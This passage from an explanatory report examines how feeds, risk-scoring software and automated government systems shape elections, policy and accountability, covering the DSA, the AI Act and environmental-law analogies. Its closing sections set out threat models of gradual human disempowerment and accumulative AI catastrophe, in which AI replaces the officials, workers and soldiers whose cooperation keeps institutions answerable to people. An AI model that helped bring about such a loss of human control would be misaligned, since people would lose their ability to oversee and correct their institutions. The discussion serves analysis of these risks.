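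On the other hand, people may stop noticing a message they see at every election. The 2012 repeat of the experiment showed little sign of this. When Jones and colleagues adjusted for users who did not log in that day, the direct effect was 0.35 points, close to the 2010 result. But two messages two years apart are weak evidence of what would happen after ten messages.

A platform could have more influence on who wins than on total turnout, because it can choose who sees a reminder. In *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026), 267 people used a simulated Facebook that reminded them of a special election. The number who said they had heard of the election rose from 55 to 131, while in an equally large group without reminders it rose from 44 to 50. The experiment did not measure votes.

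If Facebook had sent its 2010 voting reminder only to one party's supporters, and they made up half of its users, that party might have gained 170,000 votes. About 89 million people voted, so its nationwide margin would have improved by 0.19 points. Postal voting adds far more votes, but Barber and Holbein found that it raised turnout by similar amounts among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Their estimate of its effect on the Democrats' vote share is too imprecise to show whether postal voting or a one-sided reminder would do more to change who wins. Election laws also apply openly to everyone, while people who don't receive a selective reminder might never learn about it.

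### How much choice the law leaves open

If a law gives €200 a month to every household with an income below €20,000, and defines "household" and "income", any correct program produces the same payments, so the designers have almost no influence over who gets the money. If the law instead requires the benefits office to check claims with a higher risk of error, the designers choose the data, the model and the score that triggers a check. The law usually doesn't even set the objective of a commercial feed, so the company can choose to maximise watching time, subscriptions or something else.

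A researcher could code this room for choice as follows:

1. List the main design choices, such as the objective, definitions, data, thresholds and exceptions.
2. Give each choice 0 if the law settles it, 1 if the law limits the options, and 2 if the law leaves it open.
3. Ask a second person to code the same system independently, and check how often the two agree.
4. Record separately what the software actually does.

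The last step is necessary because software can break the law, as Robodebt did. The law specified which earnings officials should use, so the choice of earnings would score 0. Someone who scored only the legal text would have concluded that parliament fully controlled the calculation.

The scores also give trivial and important choices equal weight. A better measure would be the number of decisions that change when the software is run with different lawful settings. Suppose an office with 100,000 claims can lawfully check every claim that its software scores above 80, or every claim above 60. If the higher threshold selects 2,000 claims and the lower one 8,000, the designer's choice determines whether 6,000 households face a check.

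This measure is closely related to performative power, but counts only the firm's lawful actions. Researchers could calculate it with and without that limit, and the difference would be the amount of power the law removes. For most feeds, the difference would probably be small. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but it leaves the weights in the main feed largely to the company.

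Legislators may leave a threshold open so that officials can adjust it as they learn, so designers with a lot of room for choice are not necessarily acting against the legislature's wishes. Officials also had discretion before decisions were automated. Even where designers have little choice, automation can have a considerable effect, because software can apply a harsh rule to people whom busy officials would once have missed.

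### Conflicts between governments and automated systems

All the cases in the table appear in earlier sections. In some, courts or regulators tried to restrain software, and in others, a market reacted against an elected government's policy.

| Conflict | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt and Australian benefits law | July 2015 | The government ended the scheme in November 2019 | 4 years 4 months |
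| Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits office's risk scores | 2013 | The data protection authority ruled it unlawful in 2020 | About 7 years |
| British tax cuts and the gilt market | 23 September 2022 | The government had reversed most of them by 17 October | 24 days |
| RealPage's rent software and American competition law | August 2024 (lawsuit) | The company agreed to limits on its use of data in November 2025 | 15 months |
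| American tariffs and the Treasury market | 2 April 2025 | The president paused many of them on 9 April | 7 days |
| SAVE and American privacy law | June 2026 (court order) | The Supreme Court allowed its use in September while the case continues | Undecided |

The markets got a response within days or weeks, while courts and regulators took months or years. Delay costs the people affected money. The Australian government collected an average of roughly A$14 million in unlawful debts for each month that Robodebt ran. Elections were no quicker. Australians re-elected the governing coalition in the 2016 and 2019 national elections, and the scheme ended only after a legal challenge.

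But the market cases are different because investors broke no law and neither government had lost its legal power to continue. Both retreated because they expected the consequences of continuing to be too severe. Public institutions can also act quickly when they have the authority and the means. The Bank of England began buying government bonds five days after the British budget, whereas people who objected to Robodebt had to challenge their debts individually.

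The six cases are also a biased sample, because each became a scandal or court battle. When a parliament changes a tax rate, programmers normally update the software by the required date without attracting attention. Some software probably also breaks the law without anyone noticing. A better study would start with a list of new laws and court rulings and measure how long each took to change what the relevant software did.

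### Whose preferences do laws follow?

Laws in real democracies don't fully carry out the wishes of voters, though political scientists disagree about how far they fall short. Any influence that software gains over policy is therefore not necessarily a loss for voters.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) is the best-known study of the question. It used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. For each change, the researchers estimated support among middle-income people and among those at the 90th income percentile, whom they called economic elites. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and whether the change happened within four years.

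When Gilens and Page looked at middle-income support alone, it predicted policy well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When they added the other two groups to the model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence, and many journalists reported that America was an oligarchy.

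The critics' main reply is that the middle class and the affluent usually want the same things. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies, or 89.6%. On the other 185, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 98 times and the middle class 87 times. Changes that the affluent supported and the middle class opposed happened 37% of the time, compared with 26% for the reverse.

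Bashir (2015) also tested the statistical method on simulated data and reported that it would often find almost no middle-class influence even if the true influence were more than half that of the affluent. However, his simulation kept only about one in twenty of the datasets it generated. Without that filter and another questionable step, the method makes this error in fewer than 1% of runs. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against Gilens and Page, but its flaws do not affect the count of wins and losses.

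Enns (2026) makes a more serious criticism in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Gilens had earlier looked only at policies where support among income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns shows that this can hide the influence of poorer people through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears in the combined data.

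The table gives an invented example, with equal numbers of policies in each filled cell.

| Support among poorer people | Chance of adoption if the affluent are keener | Chance of adoption if poorer people are keener |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | – |
| 50% | 45% | 15% |
| 80% | – | 30% |

In both columns, 30 points more support among poorer people raises the chance of adoption by 15 points. But if a researcher combines the columns, the chance is 30% at every level of support, so poorer people seem to have no influence. This happens because policies that the affluent like more tend to have less support among poorer people and, in Gilens's data, are more likely to pass.

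In Enns's simulations, poorer people appeared to have influence even when policy followed only the affluent, because the two groups' opinions are so similar. He concludes that one cannot tell from these data whose preferences policy follows, and he does not claim to have shown that every group has equal influence. When he treated the public as a whole, its opinions predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups did.

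Years earlier, Gilens had answered a related argument by Enns, whose *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* found that policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had represented only the middle class. Gilens's reply, *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, argued that getting what you want is different from having influence. A passenger who wants to go where the driver is going will get there, but she has no control over the car, and she will find this out when they want to go to different places.

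The data also don't cover the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together, as Enns notes. In a blog exchange with Enns, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated"* (2026), Gelman accepts the statistical point but doubts that it changes the political conclusion much, because he had always understood the claim that the rich rule as a relative one. That seems right. It is still plausible that richer people have more influence, even though the stronger claim that ordinary Americans have none has lost its main support.

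This dispute affects how much political power a feed can have, because a feed that shifts average opinion will change few laws if policy ignores that opinion and more if policy follows it closely. Bashir reports that policy changes happened 23% of the time when neither income group favoured them, and 47% of the time when at least 80% of middle-income people did. If average support was about 35% in the first set and 85% in the second, each extra percentage point of support goes with a chance of adoption roughly half a point higher. If public support causes the change, a feed that raised support for a policy by three points would make its adoption about 1.5 points more likely.

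Software therefore has to be compared with democracy as it works in practice. Comparing it with an ideal democracy would mean blaming it for faults that already existed, such as the influence of donors or laws that nobody in parliament has read closely. Software can still look worse in a realistic comparison. For example, a feed that helps wealthy campaigners could add to an existing inequality.

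### Does the law's power to switch systems off settle the question?

One view is that law remains supreme because it can stop any of these systems. Courts can order an office to delete a model, legislators can ban a kind of ranking, and a central bank can buy what other investors are selling, but no algorithm can repeal a statute. On this view, platforms and vendors have only the power that governments allow them. A government that leaves a feed alone may be satisfied with it, much as parliaments leave most of their old laws in place.

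A power can also have effects without being used. Companies may avoid designs that legislators might ban, much as the officials Lindblom describes avoid policies that investors might punish. If the anticipated reactions of markets count as power, those of parliaments should too, and researchers who looked only at actual bans would underestimate the law's effect.

The opposing view is that legal supremacy means little if nobody uses it. The British monarch can legally refuse to approve an act of Parliament, but none has done so since 1708, and few people would say that the monarch controls legislation. Before legislators can correct an algorithm, they have to notice what it does, agree that the effects are harmful and find time to act. A ban is also a crude response to a feed that puts local news a few places too low. Meanwhile, the system keeps making decisions, and it may influence the voters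 and politicians who would have to act against it.

Much depends on how much disruption using the power would cause. A British monarch who refused to approve a bill would cause a constitutional crisis, whereas a court can block a data system with an order, as a federal judge did with SAVE. Stopping an automated system is more disruptive when the organisation has dismissed the people who used to do the work. The power can also be used too late to prevent lasting harm, as it was for Medicaid enrolment when Indiana cancelled its automated welfare system.

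## Who answers for effects that nobody chose, and can they be corrected?

Courts usually correct a harm by finding the person who caused it. But a feed can gradually reduce the number of people who hear about hospital closures even if its engineers never thought about hospitals and its users only watched what they liked. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about who, if anyone, holds the power behind such an effect, and their answers lead to different remedies.

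### Whose power is it?

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the power belongs to the people who control the software. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Software increases the degree of this power (how much it affects each person), its scope (how many kinds of choice it affects) and its concentration (how few people hold it).

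His example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Influencing bail decisions across many jurisdictions once required legislation or the courts. The head of the company behind COMPAS can now do it by telling the engineers to use a different definition of fairness. For example, they could make a given score mean the same risk for Black and white defendants, or make false alarms equally common in both groups. The engineers generally can't do both if the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

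Concentration also explains how small effects become power. Promoting or demoting one post hardly matters, but a platform's decisions together can shape public debate. Lazar regards this as a form of governing and concludes that the people who do it owe an explanation to the whole political community as well as to the individuals affected. Reasonably competent citizens should be able to work out whether those who govern them do so legitimately.

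Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, are more concerned that nobody answers for the combined effect of automated decisions. They call a system answerable if outsiders can inspect its records and test its performance, but accountable only if a person or institution bears responsibility and others can punish, remove or overrule them.

Suppose the benefits office's software wrongly delays 3% of claims from people who share a home and 1% of other claims. Every claimant can appeal, and those who do may get their money quickly. But nobody can tell from a single appeal that one group faces three times the risk, and looking for such differences may be nobody's job. Engin and colleagues' accumulation argument is that each decision can meet the usual standards of accountability while the overall pattern meets none of them. They want public institutions to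 monitor such patterns continuously, with the power to correct them. A parliament that checks once a session would only be reviewing decisions that had already taken effect.

The two accounts are compatible, because the owner of a platform may have the power to change its feed, as Lazar says, without anyone being able to hold the owner accountable for what the feed does. *To Democratize Algorithms*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, warns that more public debate about government algorithms would not fix the underlying imbalance of power between social groups. Consultation could make things worse by building trust in systems that keep some groups powerless. The Dutch childcare scandal fits this concern, since some of the people whom the risk model treated most harshly could not vote in national elections.

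### Is the total simply its authors' policy?

A common objection is that people wrote the rules, so the combined effect of the rules is those people's policy. Engin and colleagues reply that rules can't foresee every situation, so someone who writes a framework has not made every decision within it. The objection is more convincing for some kinds of software than for others.

Holding rule-makers responsible for a rule's total effects works well when the rule is fixed. If parliament plans to end housing benefit for households that earn more than €20,000, officials can use tax records to calculate before the vote that, say, 40,000 households will lose it. Parliament then chooses that total along with the rule. The officials who designed Robodebt are also responsible for its effects, because they could have found its fault by testing the formula on a few cases.

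Engineers choose an objective for a learned ranking model, such as watching time, and training determines which posts the model promotes to achieve it. Suppose an update raises watching time by 1% and cuts views of local news by 12%. If nobody has measured the drop in local news views, nobody has weighed it against the gain in watching time, and it makes little sense to call the drop a policy. If managers see the drop in an internal test and keep the update anyway, they have chosen to accept it.

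A company could therefore avoid responsibility by measuring only how long people watch. In negligence cases, courts have long dealt with this kind of excuse by asking what a careful person would have checked. By that standard, a platform with tens of millions of users would have a duty to look for its effects on society, including unintended ones.

The objection fails when several firms' systems interact. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking extremely high prices for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook. He worked out that one seller's program set its price slightly below the other's, at 0.9983 times as much. The other program charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price, perhaps because its owner did not have the book and planned to buy it from the first seller after getting an order. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%,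 and the higher price peaked at about $23.7 million.

Each seller had written a sensible rule, and neither had decided to charge millions. A similar process with news feeds would be much harder to notice. If two platforms compete for viewers, each might show a little less local news whenever the other did, and a platform that stopped making these cuts might lose users. Lazar's account is less helpful here, because nobody controls the combined effect.

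Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) argues that everyone who contributes to an unjust social process shares responsibility for changing it, and that people with more power over the process, or more to gain from it, should do more. This approach doesn't require finding a culprit, but it gives courts little to enforce. In practice, someone with authority over all the firms has to act, as the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee did after the gilt crisis when it recommended a common standard for liability-driven investment (LDI) funds.

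### Appeals against single decisions

European law protects people most strongly when a single automated decision seriously affects them. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

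People can also ask for an explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who could not get a cheap mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that people must receive an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

These rights could help the neighbour whose housing claim was delayed, but they would do little for the woman who never saw the report on the hospital closure, because its place in her feed had no serious effect on her. Article 22 therefore tends not to cover decisions that matter only in large numbers.

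Appeals are also a poor way to discover a pattern. If software wrongly delays 1,000 claims and 60 people appeal, the office may correct those 60 and learn nothing about the other 940. The people who appeal are unlikely to be typical, so if a platform retrained its moderation model on successful appeals, the model might improve most for the groups that complain most. Nearly 50 million moderation decisions have been overturned thanks to the DSA, which shows that individual correction can work on a huge scale, but not that the models have become fairer.

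Sometimes a court rules on a whole system rather than a single decision. In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government program that combined personal data to look for welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. Campaign groups had brought the case, so the court did not have to wait for a claim from someone wrongly accused. Data protection authorities can also investigate an entire operation. In 2021, the Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for how it had processed the nationality of childcare benefit applicants. But data protection law offers no remedy when a feed ranks local news so low that few people see it, if the feed processes personal data lawfully.

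### The Digital Services Act's duties on systemic risk

The DSA deals more directly with the combined effects of many decisions. Under Article 34, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and the companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them.

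Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include changing a recommender. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

This creates a duty to look for effects that nobody chose, which is needed when a ranking is learned. A feed that made local news less visible could be a systemic risk even if every post was legal and nobody intended the result. But the Act doesn't define a healthy level of civic discourse or specify what a feed should be compared with. A company might compare its feed with a chronological one and find an improvement, while a critic might compare it with a newspaper's front page and find harm.

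Each company also assesses only its own service. If five platforms each reduced the audience for local news by 2%, each could reasonably call its effect small. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, publishes a yearly overview of the most common risks. But the Act does not clearly require anyone to estimate the platforms' combined effect.

The companies published their first assessments in late 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, an alliance of campaign groups, reviewed them in 2025 and complained that the assessments focused too much on what users post and too little on platform design. It also wanted more data to judge whether the companies' measures worked. TikTok's later account of its work on Romania's 2024 presidential election has a similar focus. According to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul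 alegerilor din România* (2026), TikTok said it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. That figure indicates how active TikTok's moderators were, but it doesn't measure how much its recommender changed what voters saw.

The Commission has criticised assessments on other subjects in more detail. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the shopping site Temu based its assessment on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own service, seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and did not properly examine whether its recommender helped to spread them. Independent testers found that a very high percentage of the chargers they bought from Temu failed basic safety tests.

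An outside tester can buy a charger and measure whether it overheats, but no comparable test exists for effects on civic discourse. Regulators may have to rely on the companies' own figures, a danger Engin and colleagues consider familiar. The Basel II banking rules required international banks to disclose their internal risk models, but regulators often lacked the expertise to check them, and the consequences became obvious only in the financial crisis of 2008.

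Regular assessment doesn't necessarily reduce a risk either. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta identified the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest this preliminary finding.

Article 40 is meant to give outsiders better evidence. Researchers can apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and plans before asking a platform for data. Since October 2025, detailed rules have let researchers request non-public data. These may include the results of a platform's own experiments, which are far more informative about a feed's influence than the platform's ordinary records. But researchers cannot use Article 40 to make a platform run a new experiment, so they would still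 know little about effects the company had never tested.

### What enforcement has changed

The table lists the Commission's main fines and findings under the DSA between December 2025 and early December 2026.

| Date | Company | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | X | Misleading verification badge, poor archive of adverts, obstacles to researchers | €120 million fine |
| 28 May 2026 | Temu | Assessment of risks from illegal products | €200 million fine |
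| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | Unsafe and counterfeit goods | €550 million fine |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | "For You" feed | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| 17 November 2026 | Temu | Measures against illegal products | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| 30 November 2026 | Meta | Tools for reporting illegal posts | No fine, after Meta promised to make reporting easier |
| 3 December 2026 | Meta | Scam adverts | Preliminary finding of a breach |

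None of the three fines concerned a feed's influence on an election, although researchers need data from X to study such influence. The fines have become larger, and ABC News' *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods* (2026) describes the AliExpress fine as a record. But the process is slow. MLex's *Temu fined €200m under digital law in second EU non-compliance decision* (2026) notes that the Temu fine was only the second non-compliance decision, almost three years after the largest platforms first had to comply with the Act.

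The clearest practical change makes single posts easier to challenge. The EU's technology commissioner said people had sometimes needed up to 20 clicks to report illegal content on Meta's platforms but no longer do, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026).

The Temu case has gone furthest towards correcting the combined effect of many automated decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that in October the Commission accepted a plan with five measures. Temu will study the risks of its own platform, measure whether its precautions work and examine whether its recommender spreads illegal goods. It has four months to produce an interim assessment, due about 28 months after the Commission opened the case. The Commission has also found fault with Temu's existing precautions.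 The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often doesn't check the ones it gets.

The TikTok case could matter more for politics because it concerns the feed itself. In November, the Commission reached the preliminary view that the feed breaches the DSA by drawing users into harmful "rabbit holes", according to EUalive's *EU accuses TikTok of pushing users into harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026). Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the Commission told TikTok to change it. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) sees a wider shift towards challenging platform design, including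 autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. If the Commission confirms its view and the courts uphold it, regulators will have shown that they can order a platform to change how its feed ranks posts.

The main election case is still open. The independent candidate Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, but the Constitutional Court annulled it on 6 December after officials reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok that month. DailyBusiness.ro reports that the Commission was still asking the company for evidence on 8 October 2026, almost 17 months after Romanians elected a president in a new vote.

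Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, has urged the Commission to publish the results of its investigations into platforms, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026). The Romanian court cancelled more than nine million ballots within two weeks of the vote, without establishing how many of them TikTok had influenced. The Commission, by contrast, has spent nearly two years investigating and has not yet imposed a remedy.

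### The AI Act's election provisions

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Tools that only help a campaign with logistics, such as planning canvassers' routes, do not count. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

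Even when they apply, the word "intended" will limit what they cover. They clearly cover a chatbot that a party builds to win over undecided voters, but probably not a feed designed to maximise watching time, even if the feed changes more votes, because its developer has a commercial purpose. The provision is therefore better suited to deliberate persuasion than to unintended effects that accumulate, which remain mainly a matter for the DSA.

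### A model from environmental law

Environmental regulators have dealt with accumulated harm for decades. Suppose a heath can absorb 1,000 kilograms of nitrogen a year and already receives 990. Thirty farmers each apply to add one kilogram. An official who considers each farm separately will find a tiny increase and approve all thirty, so the heath will receive 1,020 kilograms. An official who has to add up the applications can approve only ten.

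Many countries therefore require some form of cumulative-effects assessment, which usually has these steps:

1. Choose what to protect, such as a river's salmon.
2. Set the area and the period to study.
3. List all the past, present and likely future activities that affect it, whoever is responsible for them.
4. Estimate their combined effect and compare it with a baseline or limit.
5. Decide whether to allow more activity, and monitor the results.

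American regulations from 1978 included the idea that individually minor actions could have a significant effect together. The EU's Habitats Directive similarly requires authorities to consider a project near a protected site in combination with others before they approve it.

A Canadian court took this approach in *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021). It found that the province had violated the treaty rights of the Blueberry River First Nations by allowing so much industrial development that they could no longer meaningfully hunt, fish and trap on their land. More than four fifths of the area lay within 500 metres of a road, well or other industrial disturbance. No single permit had caused this, but the province was responsible for the whole permit system. The court barred the province from authorising further activities that would add to the violation, and in 2023 the two sides agreed on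 limits to new development and a fund to restore the land.

Cumulative effects assessment often fails in practice. McCold and Holman (1995) reviewed 89 American environmental assessments and found that fewer than half mentioned cumulative impacts. In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), Duinker and Greig argued that the usual practice might do more harm than good. They blamed, among other things, leaving the work to companies seeking approval for a single project, and poor knowledge of the thresholds beyond which an ecosystem suffers lasting damage. Risk assessments under the DSA have similar weaknesses, since each platform assesses itself and nobody has set a threshold.

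Enforcing a limit can also provoke a political backlash. The Netherlands let farmers and builders add small amounts of nitrogen near protected natural areas because it expected total nitrogen to fall later. In 2019, its highest administrative court ruled that the government could not rely on reductions that might never happen. Thousands of projects stalled, farmers blocked roads with tractors, and a new farmers' party came first in the 2023 provincial elections.

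In 2025, the United States government withdrew its national regulations on environmental assessment, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency assessing one project does not have to study the effects of separate projects.

A similar assessment of feeds might start with a measurable outcome, such as the share of residents who have heard about planned closures of local services. A public body could survey people every year, whichever apps they use, and collect the results of platforms' own experiments. If the share fell below an agreed level, every large platform would have to report how its ranking affected local news and test an alternative. The survey could also show that the cause was something else, such as the closure of local newspapers.

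The comparison with rivers and heaths has limits. Regulators can refuse a permit for a factory, but platforms don't need permission for each ranking update. Biologists can often agree on how much nitrogen harms a plant, while citizens disagree about what good public debate looks like and have a right to do so. *Yahey* was also unusually clear because one government had issued all the permits and a treaty protected a specific way of life, whereas no treaty gives people a right to hear about hospital closures.

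### The costs of correction

A regulator that can order platforms to protect civic discourse gains some power over political speech. In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton sent Musk a public letter reminding him of the platform's duties under the Digital Services Act. The Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. The episode still showed how an official could cite a platform's vague duty to reduce harm when warning it about a particular political event.

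The rules are also politically divisive. The European Parliament adopted its special committee's recommendations on defending democracy in September 2026 by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions, according to Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania”* (2026). The American government regards parts of Europe's platform regulation as censorship, and in December 2025 it barred Breton and four European campaigners from entering the country.

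In the Romanian case, a Commission spokesman said the Commission's aim was to make sure the result reflected only the voters' choice, not to decide who should win. Regulators can make such a claim more credible by focusing on methods that don't depend on viewpoint. An order to publish the results of ranking experiments, or to offer users a different feed, gives officials less room to favour a party than an order to show less "divisive" content. Publishing the reasons for each finding and allowing appeals to a court would also help. But a neutral rule can still affect parties unequally. If one party's supporters post more material that a feed amplifies, any limit on amplification will hurt that party more.

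Monitoring also requires automation. Platforms restrict about 21 million pieces of content a day in the EU. If checking each one took a minute, regulators would need about 50,000 full-time reviewers. Engin and colleagues accept that human institutions can't work at this scale unaided, but they object to letting one AI system supervise another and calling the result accountability. A second system may find errors, but a person or institution still has to take responsibility for them because the system cannot.

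Finding a pattern takes much less work than checking every decision. Checking 40,000 decisions is enough to detect the slight shared lean described earlier, and would take one auditor roughly 95 working days at a minute each. An auditor who wanted to compare many topics, languages and groups of users would still need software to classify the posts. Since different language models often make the same mistakes, the auditor's model might fail to recognise the same local stories that the platform's model missed, and the audit would then miss the problem. To guard against this, people who don't see either model's answers could classify a random sample of posts by hand.

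## Could the process end in a lasting loss of human control?

Governments ended Robodebt and Indiana's automated welfare system because people noticed the harm, had the authority to act and could do the work another way. Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that societies slowly lose these abilities as AI replaces human participation.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a condition in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way to get it back, even if people remain alive and prosperous. Handing work to software is not enough to meet this definition. For example, a benefits office that automates every claim might still be able to rehire its caseworkers next year. A country would come much closer if nobody knew how to run such an office and ministers' orders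 to change the software had no effect.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the best-known version of this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Most earlier writing on AI catastrophes imagined machines that seize power suddenly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if AI improves in small steps and no AI system tries to take over. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

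1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these institutions in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need human labour and thought.
3. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of this work, and competition will push firms and governments to use it.
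4. As institutions come to need people less, voting and buying will also have less effect on them, and the institutions will follow other incentives more closely, such as growth or security.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state will reinforce one another.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or change outcomes, and by then they may have no means of reversing the process.

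The most original part of the argument is that people have power because others need them. A hospital has to treat its nurses tolerably because they can leave, even if no law or election requires it. This protection is easy to overlook because no economy has ever run without human workers.

Losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture could reinforce one another. If firms replaced workers with AI, wages could fall, leaving trade unions with less money for politics. The government could come to depend on the few firms that own the AI and write rules that suit them. Meanwhile, AI would produce more of what people read and watch, and some of it could make handing over further work seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this.

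### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues pay close attention to the state because it can force people to obey. The state currently needs people's cooperation in at least three ways.

Governments need people to earn money and pay tax on it. In rich countries, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in roughly half of all tax revenue. If a one-week general strike cut a government's revenue in half for that week, the government would lose about 1% of its annual revenue. If automated firms paid nine tenths of all taxes and taxes on work made up the other tenth, the same strike would cost the government about 0.2%, and it could more easily ignore the strike.

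States also need officials to carry out their decisions, and officials can delay, leak or refuse. When Missouri's government told the St. Louis election board to bar voters whom SAVE had flagged, the board refused, whereas software given the same instruction would have barred them.

Finally, rulers need soldiers and police who will obey. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but their troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones, partly because nonviolent movements can win over members of the security forces. Protesters cannot win over a drone, although they might still persuade the people who command it.

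A lasting loss of human control does not require a dictator. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, elections continue and politicians formally make the decisions, but AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft the laws and interpret them afterwards. Governments come to see human judgement as a source of delay or a security risk, so each has a reason to rely on it less, especially if rival states already do.

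### Collapse after many smaller harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different way small effects could end in disaster. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with "decisive" risk, in which a single event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, causes the catastrophe.

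Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 10 points on some scale. Each year, new harms lower this limit by one point and repairs raise it by half a point. After ten years the limit is 5, so a 6-point shock, which the society could have survived at the start, would destroy it.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Fabricated content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who already distrust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars because states can no longer coordinate.

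The gilt crisis followed a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. Borrowing had made pension funds fragile before the British budget set off their forced selling, but the Bank of England was still able to stop the selling.

One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are much more closely connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies worldwide. But the pandemic is also an example of recovery, since world output passed its pre-pandemic level in 2021.

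Kasirzadeh describes institutions that work badly until they break, while Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may work very well but no longer serve people. A remedy for one problem can therefore worsen the other. If a power company replaces its engineers with AI that repairs faults faster, blackouts become less likely, but fewer people know how to run the grid.

### Do institutions serve people only because they need them?

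David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has defended a strong version of the claim that power depends on being useful. In an interview with Wiblin, he called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. He personally estimated a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

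Pensioners are an obvious counterexample. Most no longer work, yet rich countries spend a large part of their budgets on them, because pensioners vote and younger people care about their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs. Nobody knows how governments would treat a population in which almost no one's work was needed.

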